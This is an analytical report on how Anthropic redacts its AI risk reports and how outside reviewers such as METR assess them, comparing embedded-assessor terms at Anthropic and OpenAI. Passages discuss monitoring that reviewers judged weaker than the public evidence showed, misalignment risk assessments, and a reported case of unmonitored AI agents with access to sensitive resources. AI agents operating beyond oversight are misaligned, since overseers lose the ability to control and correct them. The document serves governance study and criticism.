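| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full report, internal feedback and any outside feedback | Decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead |
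| Board and trust | The full report and internal feedback | Withhold approval if the decision relies heavily on rivals' risks; the trust can also request outside review |
| External reviewers | The full report, except where sharing would break the law or endanger Anthropic's legal rights | Publish their criticisms without confidential details |

The policy has no separate tier for regulators, so their access depends on the law. California receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, and SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

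Anthropic partly relies on staff to notice excessive redaction. According to the policy, the many employees who receive the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could do this. It is still fairly hard to conceal something that 200 people have read, but the policy doesn't specify who chooses them. Executives could choose people who helped write the report and are less likely to object to it.

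### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic uses its threshold for automated AI research to judge whether a model is highly capable. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions.

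A reviewer stands in for readers who can't see the evidence, so the policy doesn't require one when readers can see enough of it. But it also doesn't require one for a heavily redacted report on a model that Anthropic considers less capable, even if readers can't check that judgment.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. This is a real check because executives can't overrule the trust's decision. The trust has no such role in deciding whether a model is highly capable. It can request a review of any report, but the policy allows that review to be private, so the public might learn nothing from it.

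Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't have a relative, partner or housemate at the company.

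Reviewers assess whether the report gives enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also judge whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions are good, whether it has weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement between Anthropic and the reviewers. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

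The timing is less satisfactory, because an external review will often come too late to influence the decision it is about. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report.

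### What METR saw

By October 2026, METR had been reading Anthropic's unpublished material for about a year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what readers would miss. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and assessed the scope and justification of those redactions. METR (2026) later noted that it had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

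On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

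The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not change their overall conclusion.

Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold those examples, which could show an attacker or a model where the monitoring fails. But security redactions tend to remove evidence of weaknesses, so the public version can make a company look safer than it is, even if every redaction is justified. A reviewer can correct this impression without describing the weaknesses.

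The next case is harder to defend on security grounds. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

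The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of only the public version would have been more confident that the figure was below two. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model. Research figures might help a competitor, but it is hard to see how an admission of uncertainty would. Anthropic could have kept the figures secret and still published the admission.

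For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR used the private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the unpublished material changed METR's view of whether Anthropic was near a line the company had set, which is what readers of a framework most need to know.

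Reviewers can also get a company to improve its report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but found the evidence in the February report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published reviews of both the original and the expected revision. An appendix explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what had changed in response to criticism.

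### The terms for embedded assessors

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that material instead and share their evidence and conclusions. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

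Six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

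OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Within the scope agreed with each assessor |
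| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Within predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information |
| Delay | No power to delay among the announced terms | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's terms look better for finding unexpected problems, because a fixed scope can keep an assessor away from the part of the company where something has gone wrong. OpenAI uses four assessors, so it depends less on one group's judgment, but this helps most if at least two of them examine the same question.

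OpenAI has the right to request a delay, and a delay of two months could mean that a warning about a model appears after the model's release. An assessor could refuse, but it might agree in order to stay on good terms with the company that grants its access. A published limit on delays, with a note in each review stating whether OpenAI had requested a delay, would make this right harder to misuse.

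Both companies' terms are clearly better than those of METR's October review, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But outside readers can't learn much about the use of a veto from published reviews, because a vetoed review would not be published.

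### Whether a reviewer can replace publication

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal benchmark scores and training metrics and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

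Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa recounts that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions produced anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can see this range, but not some of the other evidence behind METR's judgment. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

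This is a serious problem for the idea that a reviewer can replace publication. A reviewer is a good substitute when any competent person would reach the same answer, as on a question such as whether a company ran a test on time. But when experts could reasonably disagree, readers get one team's judgment and can't form their own. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

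Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had warned about this six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra also wants companies to learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them.

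Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some force against this. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is close to instructions for doing so, and faster competitors could increase the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on these grounds. The argument is much weaker for redacting evidence about monitoring or alignment tests, because a competitor that copied Anthropic's methods might become safer.

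METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, which is an important protection. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, which they wouldn't if a reviewer had to keep quiet about redactions.

#### Who chooses the reviewer

Companies choose their own assessors and could stop cooperating with them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers no, because METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules exclude reviewers who live with its employees, but not reviewers who are friends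 with them.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also published harsh criticism of Anthropic's reports, so its record is better than Gyges's description of its position suggests. But the arrangement also has to work for reviewers with less integrity, and for findings far more damaging to Anthropic than criticism of its reports.

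Governments could choose or fund the reviewers instead. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A reviewer with a legal right of access could criticise a company without the risk of not being invited back.

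#### What the public must take on trust

Even with a fully independent reviewer, the public would have to trust that the company had handed over the evidence that mattered. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR during the acceleration assessment, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

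People who read only the public version have to trust the company even more. Anthropic's public report discloses some embarrassing failures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought well of the report, provided Anthropic had not silently left out anything worse. A reviewer with the full text can check whether the public version leaves out anything worse, but cannot check for incidents that Anthropic never wrote down.

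Reviewers are useful for checking evidence that a company can't safely publish, especially if they can say when a redaction matters and a second reviewer can examine the same material. But having reviewers is a poor reason to withhold the framework, its red lines or its old versions. A reviewer can report that a company has crossed a red line without revealing the evidence, but readers can't judge how serious that is unless they know where the line was and whether the company had recently moved it.
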